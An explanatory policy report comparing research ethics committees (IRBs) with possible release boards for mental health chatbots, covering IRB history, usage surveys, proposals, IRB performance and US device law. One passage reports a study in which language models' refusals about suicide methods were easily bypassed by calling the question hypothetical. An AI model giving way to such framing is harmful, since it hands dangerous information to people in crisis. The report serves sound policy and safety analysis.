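# Research ethics committees as a model for approving mental health chatbots, and the limits of that model for general-purpose language models

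## What are research ethics committees, and which chatbots might need similar approval?

A research ethics committee is an independent group that must approve a study on people before it can start. Researchers send the committee a protocol, which sets out what they will do, to whom and with what safeguards. The committee can approve the protocol, ask for changes or refuse it. In the United States, these committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs). Federal rules require each IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone unaffiliated with the institution, as the Office of Research Integrity's *Brief History* explains.

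Companies face no general requirement to get similar approval before releasing a chatbot, although many people now turn to chatbots when they are anxious, lonely or in despair. Some researchers and charities want outside scrutiny of these systems, and the ethics committee is an obvious model. Whether that model fits depends partly on what the committees were set up to do and partly on what kind of product a chatbot is.

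### Where ethics committees come from

Research ethics committees grew out of abusive research on people. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners during the Second World War. The war crimes trials at Nuremberg produced the Nuremberg Code, a set of standards for judging those doctors, which became the model for later codes. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service ran a study at Tuskegee, Alabama, that followed poor, rural Black men with syphilis to see how the disease developed without treatment. The researchers withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available, to avoid interrupting the study. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which created a national commission on research ethics. The US health department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), published the commission's principles in 1979 as *The Belmont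 Report*.

The commission had eleven members, including physicians, ethicists and lawyers, which is close to the mix a board for chatbots would need. It settled on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm and making the benefits outweigh the risks by as much as possible. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. The men at Tuskegee carried the burdens of research on a disease that was not confined to people like them.

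The commission also had to say which activities needed review, and it drew a distinction between practice and research that matters a great deal for chatbots. The Belmont Report defines practice as interventions designed solely to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research is an activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to general knowledge. A psychologist who tries an unusual breathing exercise with one client, for that client's sake, is practising. If the same psychologist randomly assigns the exercise to half of a hundred clients to learn whether it works, that is research, and a committee must see the protocol first.

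The commission stated that a new or untested procedure is not research merely because it is new. However, it said that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage, and it made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on this. Any element of research in an activity is enough to require review, even if the rest is practice. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this approach a "segregation model" because it treats research and practice as mutually exclusive, even though they often occur together.

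A company that runs a trial to find out whether its chatbot relieves depression is doing research. If it releases the same chatbot in an app store, it is offering a service, and the reasoning behind ethics committees does not apply. The release does not fit easily under clinical practice either, because no clinician has met the user and there may be very little evidence that the chatbot will help.

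Supporters of a release board (a body that would have to approve a chatbot before the public could use it) can argue that an untested chatbot is the kind of radical novelty the commission wanted studied early. The reply is that ethics committees exist to protect people who take on risk so that others can learn. The commission saw a research subject as essentially a volunteer, who might want to know more about the risks than a patient seeking needed care would. Someone who opens a chatbot to get help resembles the patient in that respect. That person may need just as much protection, but the case for a release board has to rest on the product's risks rather than on the history of research ethics.

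### Three kinds of product

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. They then train it further, often on examples and ratings of good answers, so that it behaves like a helpful assistant. Older support chatbots often chose their replies from a script, which a reviewer could in principle read in full. Nobody writes a language model's replies in advance, so there is no script to review. The model may also reply differently to the same message on different occasions, and developers find out how it behaves mainly by testing it.

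People use these models for emotional support through quite different products. A group of doctors, cognitive scientists, computer scientists and policy researchers wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration on behalf of Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) and two other universities. They sorted the products into three categories.

- **Purpose-built mental health chatbots.** The maker designs and offers the product for emotional support or treatment. Ash is an example. Quality varies widely: some makers publish research, while hundreds of other apps disclose little about the model they use or the evidence behind it. Anyone could build such an app, the group warned, and market it as an AI therapist.
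- **Persona products.** A thin layer of software sits between the user and a general-purpose model and instructs the model to play a part, such as a therapist. CounselorGPT, which runs on ChatGPT, is an example. Users have sent hundreds of thousands of messages to personas of this sort.
- **General-purpose language models.** ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are offered for almost any task, and their very large user bases bring their troubles to them along with their spreadsheets and homework.

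These categories can overlap. A purpose-built chatbot may run on a language model (the base model) that another company supplies and updates. Someone who writes a therapist persona may control only its instructions. A product's intended use, meaning what its maker says or shows it is for, largely decides whether regulators treat it as a medical device. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, says only that some of the chatbots people use for their mental health may have medical purposes and fall under device rules, while others may not (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told MedCity News that almost every chatbot's terms call it a wellness tool and say it does not provide therapy (*Faceless Advice, Real Consequences*).

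### How many people use them

According to the MHRA announcement of 23 November 2026, 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The announcement did not name its source, but the figure and wording match a poll that the market research firm Censuswide carried out for the charity Mental Health UK between 27 October and 3 November 2025. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that the poll surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, and that the 37% combines those who answered "regularly" and "occasionally". Use peaked at 64% among people aged 25 to 34 and fell to 15% among those aged 55 and over.

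In that poll, 66% of the people who had used a chatbot in this way reported using general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI. Only 29% reported using platforms made for mental health, such as Wysa or Woebot. The 66% figure is the poll's most important number for the design of a release board, because a board with authority over only purpose-built chatbots would not cover most of this use.

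American figures are lower and vary with the question. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in which 24% had used language models for mental health purposes. In a February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% used chatbots for "emotional support or advice" and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). "Wellbeing" is broader than "emotional support", so someone who asks a chatbot for tips on sleeping better could truthfully answer yes to the British question and no to Pew's. The gap between 37% and 10% is therefore poor evidence that Britons rely on chatbots nearly four times as much as Americans do.

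Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These figures cover only people who already use AI, so they are not comparable with the figures for all adults, but they suggest that use is most common among the people with the most at stake. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* describes an American study in which 19.2% of adolescents used chatbots when sad, nervous or stressed, and most did not tell their parents.

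It is much harder to tell from surveys whether using chatbots for support does good or harm. In the Mental Health UK poll, two-thirds of those who had used them this way found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said that using a chatbot had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The group was about 740 people (37% of 2,000), so that 9% is fewer than 70 respondents, who judged for themselves whether the chatbot was the cause. This evidence justifies concern but is far too weak to establish a rate of harm.

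A board that can block a chatbot's release can also take away something people rely on. *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports a survey, commissioned by the mental health charity Mind, of people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health in the past year. Three in five had done so instead of using more formal support such as talking therapies. Of those, 31% preferred AI and 18% could not get formal support at all. That 18% may have no alternative to an unapproved chatbot. But Mind had received no safeguarding concerns about AI before 2026, and by July they made up nearly a tenth of all the safeguarding concerns it had received that year.

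### The proposal, and who has come near it

Under this proposal, the law would require a release board to include clinicians, ethicists and lawyers, and a company could not legally offer its chatbot to the public without the board's approval. Many people have called for parts of this. Their proposals differ in who examines the chatbot, whether the examination happens before release, and whether anyone can block the release.

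Annika Marie Schoene, a research scientist at Northeastern University, has publicly compared chatbot regulation with research ethics. In 2025 she led a study of six publicly available language models. The models at first refused to discuss methods of suicide, but their safeguards were easy to get around, for instance by calling the question hypothetical. She told MedCity News that IRBs were created after Tuskegee, and that apparently not enough people have suffered yet for chatbots to be regulated. Her argument was about the timing of regulation, and she did not describe what a board for chatbots would look like.

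In *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*, a one-page comment in *Nature*, Ben-Zion (2025) asked for clinicians and ethicists to be involved, which comes closer to the membership of a research ethics committee. He also asked for regular audits of emotionally responsive systems, but a company could pass every audit he describes without ever having needed permission to launch. An auditor examines a system, often one already in use, and reports what is wrong with it. Someone else must then decide whether to withdraw it.

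Mindy Nunez Duffourc, Falk Gerrik Verhees and Stephen Gilbert came closer to the committee model on timing, because they recommend mandatory risk assessments before market entry, along with robust age verification (TU Dresden, 2025). Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* adds that they want chatbots to refrain from impersonating therapists, and that they want simple open-access tools that could test chatbots for safety on an ongoing basis. They do not ask for a committee. A company can carry out its own risk assessment, and unless a regulator has to accept the result, the company only has to do the assessment, not pass it.

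The Stanford HAI group wants a trusted third party to evaluate chatbots, and suggests the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) face recognition tests as one possible model. Vendors submit their systems to NIST, which measures accuracy and demographic bias. Similar tests for chatbots would give outsiders independent results to compare, but a poor score would not ban a chatbot. The group would also require companies to designate separate "therapy" versions of their chatbots, which would give an evaluator or a board a specific product to examine.

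One of Mental Health UK's principles is that every new tool must be "independently tested and proven to be safe and effective" before it is introduced into practice. Taken literally, this is a higher bar than most of the other proposals set. However, the charity names no body to apply the principle and no consequence for a company that ignores it.

The closest legal parallel is in China, where the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities*, universities, medical institutions and companies engaged in "AI science and technology activities" should set up their own ethics committees. In a machine translation on the blog b2fxxx (2026), Article 10 calls for members with backgrounds in AI technology, its application,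 ethics and law, but does not list clinicians. Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that the agencies singled out, among other things, human-machine fusion systems that significantly affect people's behaviour or psychological states, though it is unclear whether an ordinary support chatbot counts as one. In May the ministry began piloting the review system in selected regions, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks that prompted the pilot.

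So China has committees with ethical and legal members, and its government regards emotional dependence as within their remit. But the committees are not independent of the companies. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes the system on which the measures build as self-review by institutions, with outside expert review added for high-risk cases. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* notes that the authorities may waive expert review where other AI rules, such as those for generative AI services, already cover the ethical requirements. The measures also carry no penalties of their own, which leaves enforcement to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

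## How do research ethics committees decide, and how well do they protect people?

A research ethics committee works mostly from documents. Its members read a study's plan, discuss it and vote before anyone joins the study. In the United States, the procedure comes mainly from the Common Rule, a set of regulations that HHS and 19 other federal departments and agencies follow, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.) The FDA has similar rules for research on drugs and medical devices.

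Suppose a team at an American university has a federal grant to test a mental health chatbot. The team wants to recruit 200 adults with depression, give half the chatbot for eight weeks, keep the other half on a waiting list and compare their symptoms at the end.

### From submission to vote

Someone must first decide whether the study needs review, and federal guidance says the researcher should not make that decision. The Common Rule, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, exempts several kinds of low-risk research, including many surveys and "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who have agreed to take part. These interventions, such as playing an online game, must be brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting effect, so eight weeks of chatbot conversations with depressed people would not qualify.

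The committee next decides how thorough the review should be. A study carries "minimal risk" if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no greater than people encounter in daily life or in a routine examination. Some minimal-risk studies qualify for expedited review, in which a single experienced member can approve the protocol, but only the full board can reject it. The chatbot trial would probably go to the full board, because some participants may become suicidal during the eight weeks and a bad reply could make things worse.

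An IRB must have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, but one person can fill both roles. The FDA's parallel rule, also in the eCFR, sets the same minimum and also requires members with varied backgrounds. The board does not have to include an ethicist or a lawyer. The Common Rule does require people who know the applicable law and the standards of professional conduct, but the institution decides who they are. If a board regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups, such as children or people with impaired decision-making, the institution must consider appointing someone with experience of working with them, but it does not have to appoint anyone.

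A board can also invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote. If none of its members understood language models, it could ask a computer scientist to explain how the chatbot might fail. Members with a conflict of interest in a study may not take part in its review, except to answer the board's questions.

The quorum is a majority of the members, including at least one non-scientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. A five-member board can therefore meet with three people and approve a study with two votes. Large institutions usually have bigger boards, and each committee at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) has substantially more than five members. The chair does not have to attend, according to UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*. Neither does the member from outside the institution, although some institutions require it.

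The UK has traditionally been more prescriptive than the US Common Rule, which sets no deadline for a decision and requires only one non-scientist on a board of any size. The UK's 2004 clinical trials regulations required at least a third of a committee's members to be lay people and gave the committee 60 days to reach an opinion on most trials. National procedures set the quorum at seven. Amendments to the regulations took effect in April 2026.

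### What the committee has to find

To approve the chatbot trial, the IRB must conclude that it meets every one of these criteria:

- The team has minimised the risks by using a sound research design and avoiding unnecessary exposure to risk. For the chatbot trial, this might mean having a clinician on call and excluding people in immediate danger.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits that participants can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce.
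- The selection of participants is fair. The team should not recruit people merely because they are easy to reach or to persuade.
- Participants will give informed consent, which in this case includes understanding that they are talking to a computer program and that nobody yet knows whether it helps.
- The team will document that consent, unless the board has grounds to waive the requirement.
- Where appropriate, the team will monitor the data to keep participants safe. It might appoint a data and safety monitoring board, an independent group that reviews results during a trial and can recommend stopping it.
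- Where appropriate, the team will protect participants' privacy and keep their data confidential. Transcripts of conversations about depression are a clear case.

If some participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must also include extra safeguards for them.

A study's design must be sound for ethical as well as scientific reasons, because a study that cannot answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. The board does not have to find that the chatbot works, since the trial is meant to test that. A board deciding whether to release a chatbot would have no later trial to rely on, so it could not use these criteria unchanged and would need to decide how much evidence of benefit is enough.

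Under the criterion on risks and benefits, the board should count only the risks that the research itself adds, not those of any treatment that participants would receive anyway. It should also not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

This second limit matters a great deal for chatbots. An IRB could ask whether the 100 people using the chatbot might come to depend on it during the trial, but not whether a successful trial would lead insurers to stop paying for human therapists, or encourage millions of lonely people to talk to software instead of each other. The clause is also lopsided, because an IRB counts the importance of the expected knowledge in a study's favour but ignores harm from the later use of that knowledge.

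There are good reasons for the restriction. Five or ten people at a university are poorly placed to predict how a finding will change society, and if they could refuse a study because they disliked its possible political consequences, they could censor research. But a release board would decide on the later use itself. If it had the same restriction, it would have to ignore many of the effects that make people want such a board.

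### After the vote

If the board refuses the trial, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researchers respond. University officials can block a study the board has approved but cannot overturn a refusal. This gives a lot of power to a volunteer committee whose own institution stands to gain from the research.

Once the trial begins, the full board must review it again at least once a year, and more often if the risks warrant it. The researchers must report unanticipated problems that put participants or others at risk. If they want to change the protocol, for example by recruiting teenagers, they need approval for the amendment before they act on it. The exception is a change needed to remove an immediate hazard, which they can make at once. (Whether software that changes every few weeks could live under such a rule is a question for a later section.)

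The board may observe the research or the consent process, or send someone else to do so. It can suspend or end its approval if the researchers break its conditions or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Annual review normally stops when the only remaining work is analysing data or collecting follow-up data from participants' ordinary care.

Boards vary in how closely they watch a study after approving it. GAO interviewed 11 organisations that run IRBs, six of them independent and five affiliated with institutions such as universities or hospitals. Ten said they would visit a research site, or ask their institution to, if they had cause for concern. Six carried out routine visits, either themselves or through their institution. Two independent boards that made no routine visits said they expected the study's sponsor to oversee the sites and report any breaches.

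### What makes the decision binding

The IRB has power over the chatbot trial because the trial depends on federal money. An institution that wants federal funding for research on people must promise in writing to follow the Common Rule. It must also certify that an IRB has approved each study that needs review, and the research may "under no condition" begin before the funder has received that certification. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, can restrict or suspend an institution's written promise. Suspension would put all of the institution's federally funded research on people at risk, not just the study that went wrong.

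The FDA's rules cover research on the products it regulates, whoever funds it. If an IRB breaks these rules, the FDA can withhold approval of new studies, stop existing ones from enrolling people and ultimately disqualify the board. Researchers who skip review may also be unable to publish, because the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects authors to state whether an ethics committee approved their work.

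Research that has no federal funding and does not involve an FDA-regulated product can fall outside both sets of rules, though states or institutions may impose their own. GAO gives privately funded research on new surgical techniques as an example. A company that uses its own money to test a "wellness" chatbot on its customers could also fall outside the rules if the chatbot is not a medical device. The test would be research by the Belmont Report's definition, yet federal law might not require the company to ask anyone's permission. The ethics committee system therefore does not cover all experiments with chatbots, let alone their release.

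### Few inspections and no measure of success

GAO counted about 2,300 active IRBs in the United States, run by about 1,800 organisations. Its report, which covers fiscal years 2010 to 2021, describes two agencies that inspect IRBs in very different ways.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed, 2010 to 2021 | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | about 133 | about 7 |
| Share inspected each year | about 13% of organisations running IRBs | less than 1% of IRBs |
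| Studies whose files inspectors examine | up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
| Inspectors watch the board meet | no | yes, one or two meetings |
| Findings | 4% of inspections found problems serious enough for official action | 52% of routine inspections found that the IRB had broken the rules |

The two percentages in the last row measure different things. The FDA's 4% covers only its most serious category, while OHRP's 52% includes any breach of the rules by the board. OHRP also completed just 29 routine inspections in those 12 years, and chose them partly by looking for signs of trouble. Even so, a team that examines dozens of studies and watches a meeting is likely to find problems that an inspector with three files will miss, so the FDA's low figure is weak evidence that boards are working well.

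Many of the inspectors' findings concerned poor record-keeping. In the FDA's formal letters to IRBs, the most common failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Some of OHRP's findings bore more directly on participants. For example, some boards approved consent forms that did not sufficiently explain the risks, or approved research without enough information to judge it. Serious consequences were rare. The FDA required eight IRBs to take steps such as halting new approvals or suspending enrolment, and OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board or institution.

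The agencies also had poor information for choosing which boards to inspect. Both consider how many protocols each board has reviewed, a number that the boards report themselves and OHRP does not verify. One organisation with eight boards entered their combined total for each one, which made its workload look eight times as large as it was.

GAO's most important finding was that neither agency had ever assessed how well IRBs protect people. Their inspections check whether a board follows the regulations, but a board could do so and still make bad decisions. The HHS inspector general had already recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential bioethics commission asked for something similar in 2011.

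Part of the reason is that success is hard to define. SUPPORT, a trial of oxygen levels for premature babies, ran at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009. The researchers randomly assigned the babies to a lower or higher range of oxygen, both within the professional guidelines of the time. Babies in the lower range had less of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. OHRP concluded in 2013 that the consent forms approved by the lead site's IRB did not describe all the reasonably foreseeable risks, including the possibly higher risk of death.

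Deaths would be a poor measure of that board's performance, because premature babies need oxygen whether or not they are in a trial, and some die. The trial also led the American Academy of Pediatrics to change its guidelines in favour of higher oxygen levels. But the board approved forms that left out something most parents would want to know. OHRP put its enforcement action on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable. It published a draft in 2014 but had not finalised it by January 2023.

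A release board would have the same measurement problem. Some people who use a mental health chatbot will harm themselves, as some people with depression do without one, so no one could tell from the number of these cases alone whether the board was right to approve the product.

### What has changed since 2023

GAO made four recommendations, and HHS agreed with them. As of December 2025, three were still open, according to GAO's tracking page. OHRP was still working on the accuracy of its data and a new way of choosing boards to inspect, and it said staff cuts had slowed it down.

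The FDA had made more progress. It found that independent IRBs, which belong to no organisation that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent IRB at least once every five years. Inspecting every IRB that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times the current number. To increase that number, the FDA has introduced remote assessments and is exploring AI tools.

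GAO closed its recommendation on effectiveness as implemented, although the agencies had adopted no new measure. GAO judged that they had met the intent by convening experts and discussing the options. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, one of the groups the agencies consulted, recommended among other things that the government develop new tools and fund research on how to measure effectiveness. HHS then abolished the committee, effective 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page.

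OHRP has shrunk since GAO's review, when it had about 21 staff, three or four of them in the division responsible for compliance. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that cuts in the spring of 2025 left it with about ten, compared with about 40 at full strength. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that the government dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, in July 2025 after six months in the post. The official answer is still that nobody has measured how well IRBs protect people, and the office best placed to try now has fewer staff.

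### One protocol, different answers

Another way to test committees is to give several of them the same study. If they apply the same rules, they should mostly agree.

In *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), Green and colleagues describe seeking approval for a single observational study at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted. The paperwork took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

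Some disagreement between committees is reasonable. The Common Rule expects boards to be sensitive to community attitudes, and people in different places may weigh a risk differently. But local values do not easily explain these results. The clinics all belonged to one national health system, and deciding whether a study qualifies for an exemption mainly requires reading the regulation correctly.

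In a harsher test in 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device, wrote a protocol for testing it on people and sought approval from three independent IRBs. One approved the study. That board agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated research and later closed. The investigators also registered a fictitious IRB with OHRP, which accepted it. HHS officials said the department did not check whether registration information was true and lacked the staff to do so. Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the test showed that a fabricated study could be approved and that registration was not evidence of competence.

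The government has responded to duplicated and conflicting reviews mainly by requiring fewer of them. Since 2020 the Common Rule has generally required American institutions that work together on a federally funded study to rely on a single IRB. This spares researchers from satisfying 43 committees, but it does not make committees more consistent with one another, and it removes the second opinion that might have caught a mistake. Klote, who dealt with the requirement in her earlier job at the VA, told Defino that complying was "incredibly difficult" and that the agency had to grant multiple waivers. She also said that nobody had collected data on whether the requirement works.

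The FDA proposed a similar rule in 2022 for the research it regulates, but it was unclear in 2026 whether the rule had been finalized. BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted in June that a single-IRB requirement for industry trials would need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still called it a potential rulemaking in July. But an August summary by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, lists a "Single IRB Rule" under the heading of final actions and guidance.

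A national release board would make one decision per chatbot, as a single IRB does for a study. This would avoid contradictory decisions, but nobody could judge how reliable the board was by comparing its decisions with those of other boards. One way to test its reliability would be to occasionally send it a fictitious application.

### How long review takes

Researchers complain about delay more than almost anything else. In a RAND Corporation survey that GAO cites, Berry and colleagues (2019) examined review times at 263 government, hospital and university IRBs. For studies that needed full-board review, the average time from submission to final approval ranged from about 25 days at government boards to about 44 days at university boards.

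Independent boards seem to be faster than affiliated ones. In GAO's sample, two independent boards reported taking about three weeks to reach final approval, while two affiliated boards reported about 18 weeks. Results from four organisations can't be generalised to the whole country, but GAO's interviews and the articles it reviewed also suggest that independent boards are faster. Affiliated boards rely largely on unpaid volunteers with other jobs and meet less often, while independent boards can pay their members and may meet several times a week.

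Part of the extra time is useful. Some university boards try to improve a study's design as well as check whether it would harm anyone, and universities may also send protocols to a separate scientific committee. This helps participants when the suggestions are good, because a better design makes the risk more worthwhile. Other requests, such as adding irrelevant wording to a consent form, only use up time.

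The current American government regards speed as a matter of national competition. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to keep early clinical research in the United States, says that IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can delay the first patient's enrolment by up to 13 months, whereas trials in Australia can begin within 70 days of the final protocol. HHS promises "significant IRB reform" to speed up later-stage trials and reduce paperwork.

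That 13-month figure is a maximum, and it includes time spent negotiating contracts. The same document lists budget and contract negotiations as key obstacles to opening a trial site. If RAND's averages are still roughly right, the ethics committee accounts for one or two months.

A wait of a month or two would be tolerable for a chatbot that a company launches once, but much harder to accept for every revision of a product that changes often. Some of the harm from waiting would fall on people who have no other source of support.

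### Boards paid by those they review

Independent IRBs charge fees to the companies and institutions whose studies they review. They make up 2% of American boards, but their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic may have reduced the work of universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021, though the trend had begun well before then.

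The market is also highly concentrated. Private equity firms bought independent boards and merged them, and two of the resulting companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. That was roughly 44% of all the investigational drug research in the FDA's data.

A board that depends on fees may have a reason to please its customers. Most of the experts GAO interviewed were concerned that the pursuit of profit or speed might have made investor-owned boards less attentive to possible harm. Three said for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a protocol, and to do so quickly, to satisfy a client. Some of these companies also sell other services to the same clients, such as advice on designing trials, and their investors may own shares in firms that sponsor research.

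There is little hard evidence that this leads to worse decisions. The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all its inspections. The difference is small, and the measure mostly picks up poor paperwork. The experts also saw advantages in private investment, including well-trained staff and better resources. Five of the six independent boards in GAO's sample said they barred people involved in business operations from sitting on the board, and some said they barred board members from owning shares in the company. Federal rules don't require these restrictions, because they cover the conflicts of interest of individual members but not those of the organisation that runs the board.

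University boards also have conflicts of interest, because their institutions receive money for the research under review and their members often have ties to industry. Campbell and colleagues surveyed IRB members at academic institutions in *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (2015), which GAO summarises. Among those who reported having had a conflict of interest, 20% did not always disclose it to the board, 32% did not always leave the room during the discussion, and 25% had voted on the protocol in question even though the rules forbade it. Disclosure had improved since ten years earlier, when 45% had not always disclosed such conflicts.

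For a release board, the lesson from both kinds of IRB is that the source of the money matters less than who controls it. Chatbot companies could reasonably pay for the review of their own products through a fixed fee. If they could also choose among competing boards, each board would have a reason to be the quickest and most agreeable. (Panels that a company sets up for itself raise a different problem, because the company can ignore their advice.)

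### What defenders can say

Defenders of ethics committees can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still believe that the committees do a great deal of good, mainly through deterrence. Researchers know that people outside their team will read the protocol, so they are unlikely to propose anything like the Tuskegee study. Very few refusals could therefore mean either that a committee is a rubber stamp or that it has taught researchers what not to submit.

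A related argument is that review improves studies before any committee meets. A researcher who must explain on a form how she will respond to a suicidal participant has to plan a response, and she may consult colleagues or add a safeguard while drafting. The committee then sees a better protocol and has little to change. Research that compares protocols only before and after the committee's comments would not measure this benefit.

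Defenders can also point out that IRBs were never meant to protect people on their own. Sponsors, institutions, investigators and federal agencies share the job, which is one reason the boards' contribution is hard to isolate. But this argument does little to help the boards, because nobody can show that their contribution is large if nobody can identify it.

Deterrence is the most persuasive of these arguments, and it probably applies to chatbots too. A company that expected clinicians and lawyers to examine its product would have a strong reason to test, before applying, how it responds to users in crisis. But a defender can use the argument to excuse almost any record, crediting deterrence whether a committee refuses many studies or none. Deterrence also requires a real threat, and the board that approved GAO's invented device would not have deterred anyone who knew how the board worked.

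GAO lists several methods that experts have suggested and that could provide better evidence, including peer audits of board meetings, mock protocols with known ethical flaws, and surveys that ask participants whether they felt protected. Existing quality checks do not provide this evidence. The only active accreditor of American research protection programmes sends reviewers to interview staff about their policies, but it does not audit the boards' meetings or decisions. It charges between about $13,000 and $91,000 for initial accreditation. Officials at both OHRP and the FDA said there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

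Federal agencies can also test the rules themselves, because they may waive parts of the Common Rule. Klote wanted to use that power to run randomised trials of different review requirements, so that future rules could be based on data rather than expert opinion. The VA had agreed to pay for a coordinator for five years, and the written agreement was awaiting signature when she lost her job. She told Defino that she did not know what had happened to it and doubted that OHRP had the staff to take on anything new.

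## Who must approve a mental health chatbot before release today?

In most places, nobody has to approve a mental health chatbot before the public can use it, unless its maker presents it as a treatment for a medical condition. An ethics committee may have reviewed a trial of the same product, but its authority ends with the trial. Whether the chatbot then needs approval for release depends mainly on what its maker claims and where the user lives.

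### One chatbot, before and after its trial

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". An eight-week trial of a chatbot with 200 depressed adults fits this definition, so an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the trial before it begins.

Suppose the trial goes well and the company that makes the chatbot puts it in an app store a month later. The software is the same, and the people who download it may be just as depressed as the participants were. But the company is now offering a service, so the IRB that protected 200 participants has no authority over the release, even if 200,000 people use the app. People whom the trial excluded can sign up, no clinician has to be on call, and a page of terms and conditions replaces the consent form.

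The company will probably keep experimenting. If it shows half its users a warmer greeting to see whether they stay subscribed longer, it is running a randomised experiment on people who may be unwell. It can argue that it only wants to improve its own product, not to gain general knowledge. If the experiment involves neither federal money nor an FDA-regulated product, the company may not need that argument under federal law.

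For a new drug, this boundary causes little trouble, because the FDA takes over where the ethics committee stops. It examines the trial results and decides whether the company may sell the drug. But the FDA takes over for a chatbot only if the chatbot is a medical device, and the maker has a good deal of control over whether it is one.

### How intended use decides who reviews a chatbot in the US

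American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A chatbot whose maker says it "treats major depressive disorder" is therefore a device, while one whose maker says it "helps you handle everyday stress" probably is not, even if both run on the same model and give the same replies.

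The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a briefing paper for outside advisers, also describes a middle category of software that meets the definition of a device but poses so little risk that the agency does not intend to enforce the rules. The FDA calls this enforcement discretion. One example is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a psychiatric diagnosis who feel more anxious than usual. Most mental health apps on sale are consumer wellness products that the agency has never reviewed.

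A maker cannot escape review just by adding a disclaimer. The FDA looks for the maker's "objective intent", and the evidence can include the product's design, its distribution, and the company's statements. In principle, the agency could decide that an app with a wellness label really provides therapy. But it would have to check more than the label of each such app, and there are tens of thousands of mental health apps.

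According to the National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026), many AI companies try to stay outside FDA regulation by positioning their products as "general wellness". The article points out that they then lose the benefit of FDA authorisation, which shows patients and clinicians that a product has passed a reasonably rigorous review.

If a chatbot is a device and poses more than minimal risk, the maker must normally go through one of three kinds of review before selling it:

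- **Premarket approval** is for high-risk devices. The maker must show independently that the device is safe and effective.
- **De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk and no earlier equivalent on the market.
- **510(k) notification** is for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

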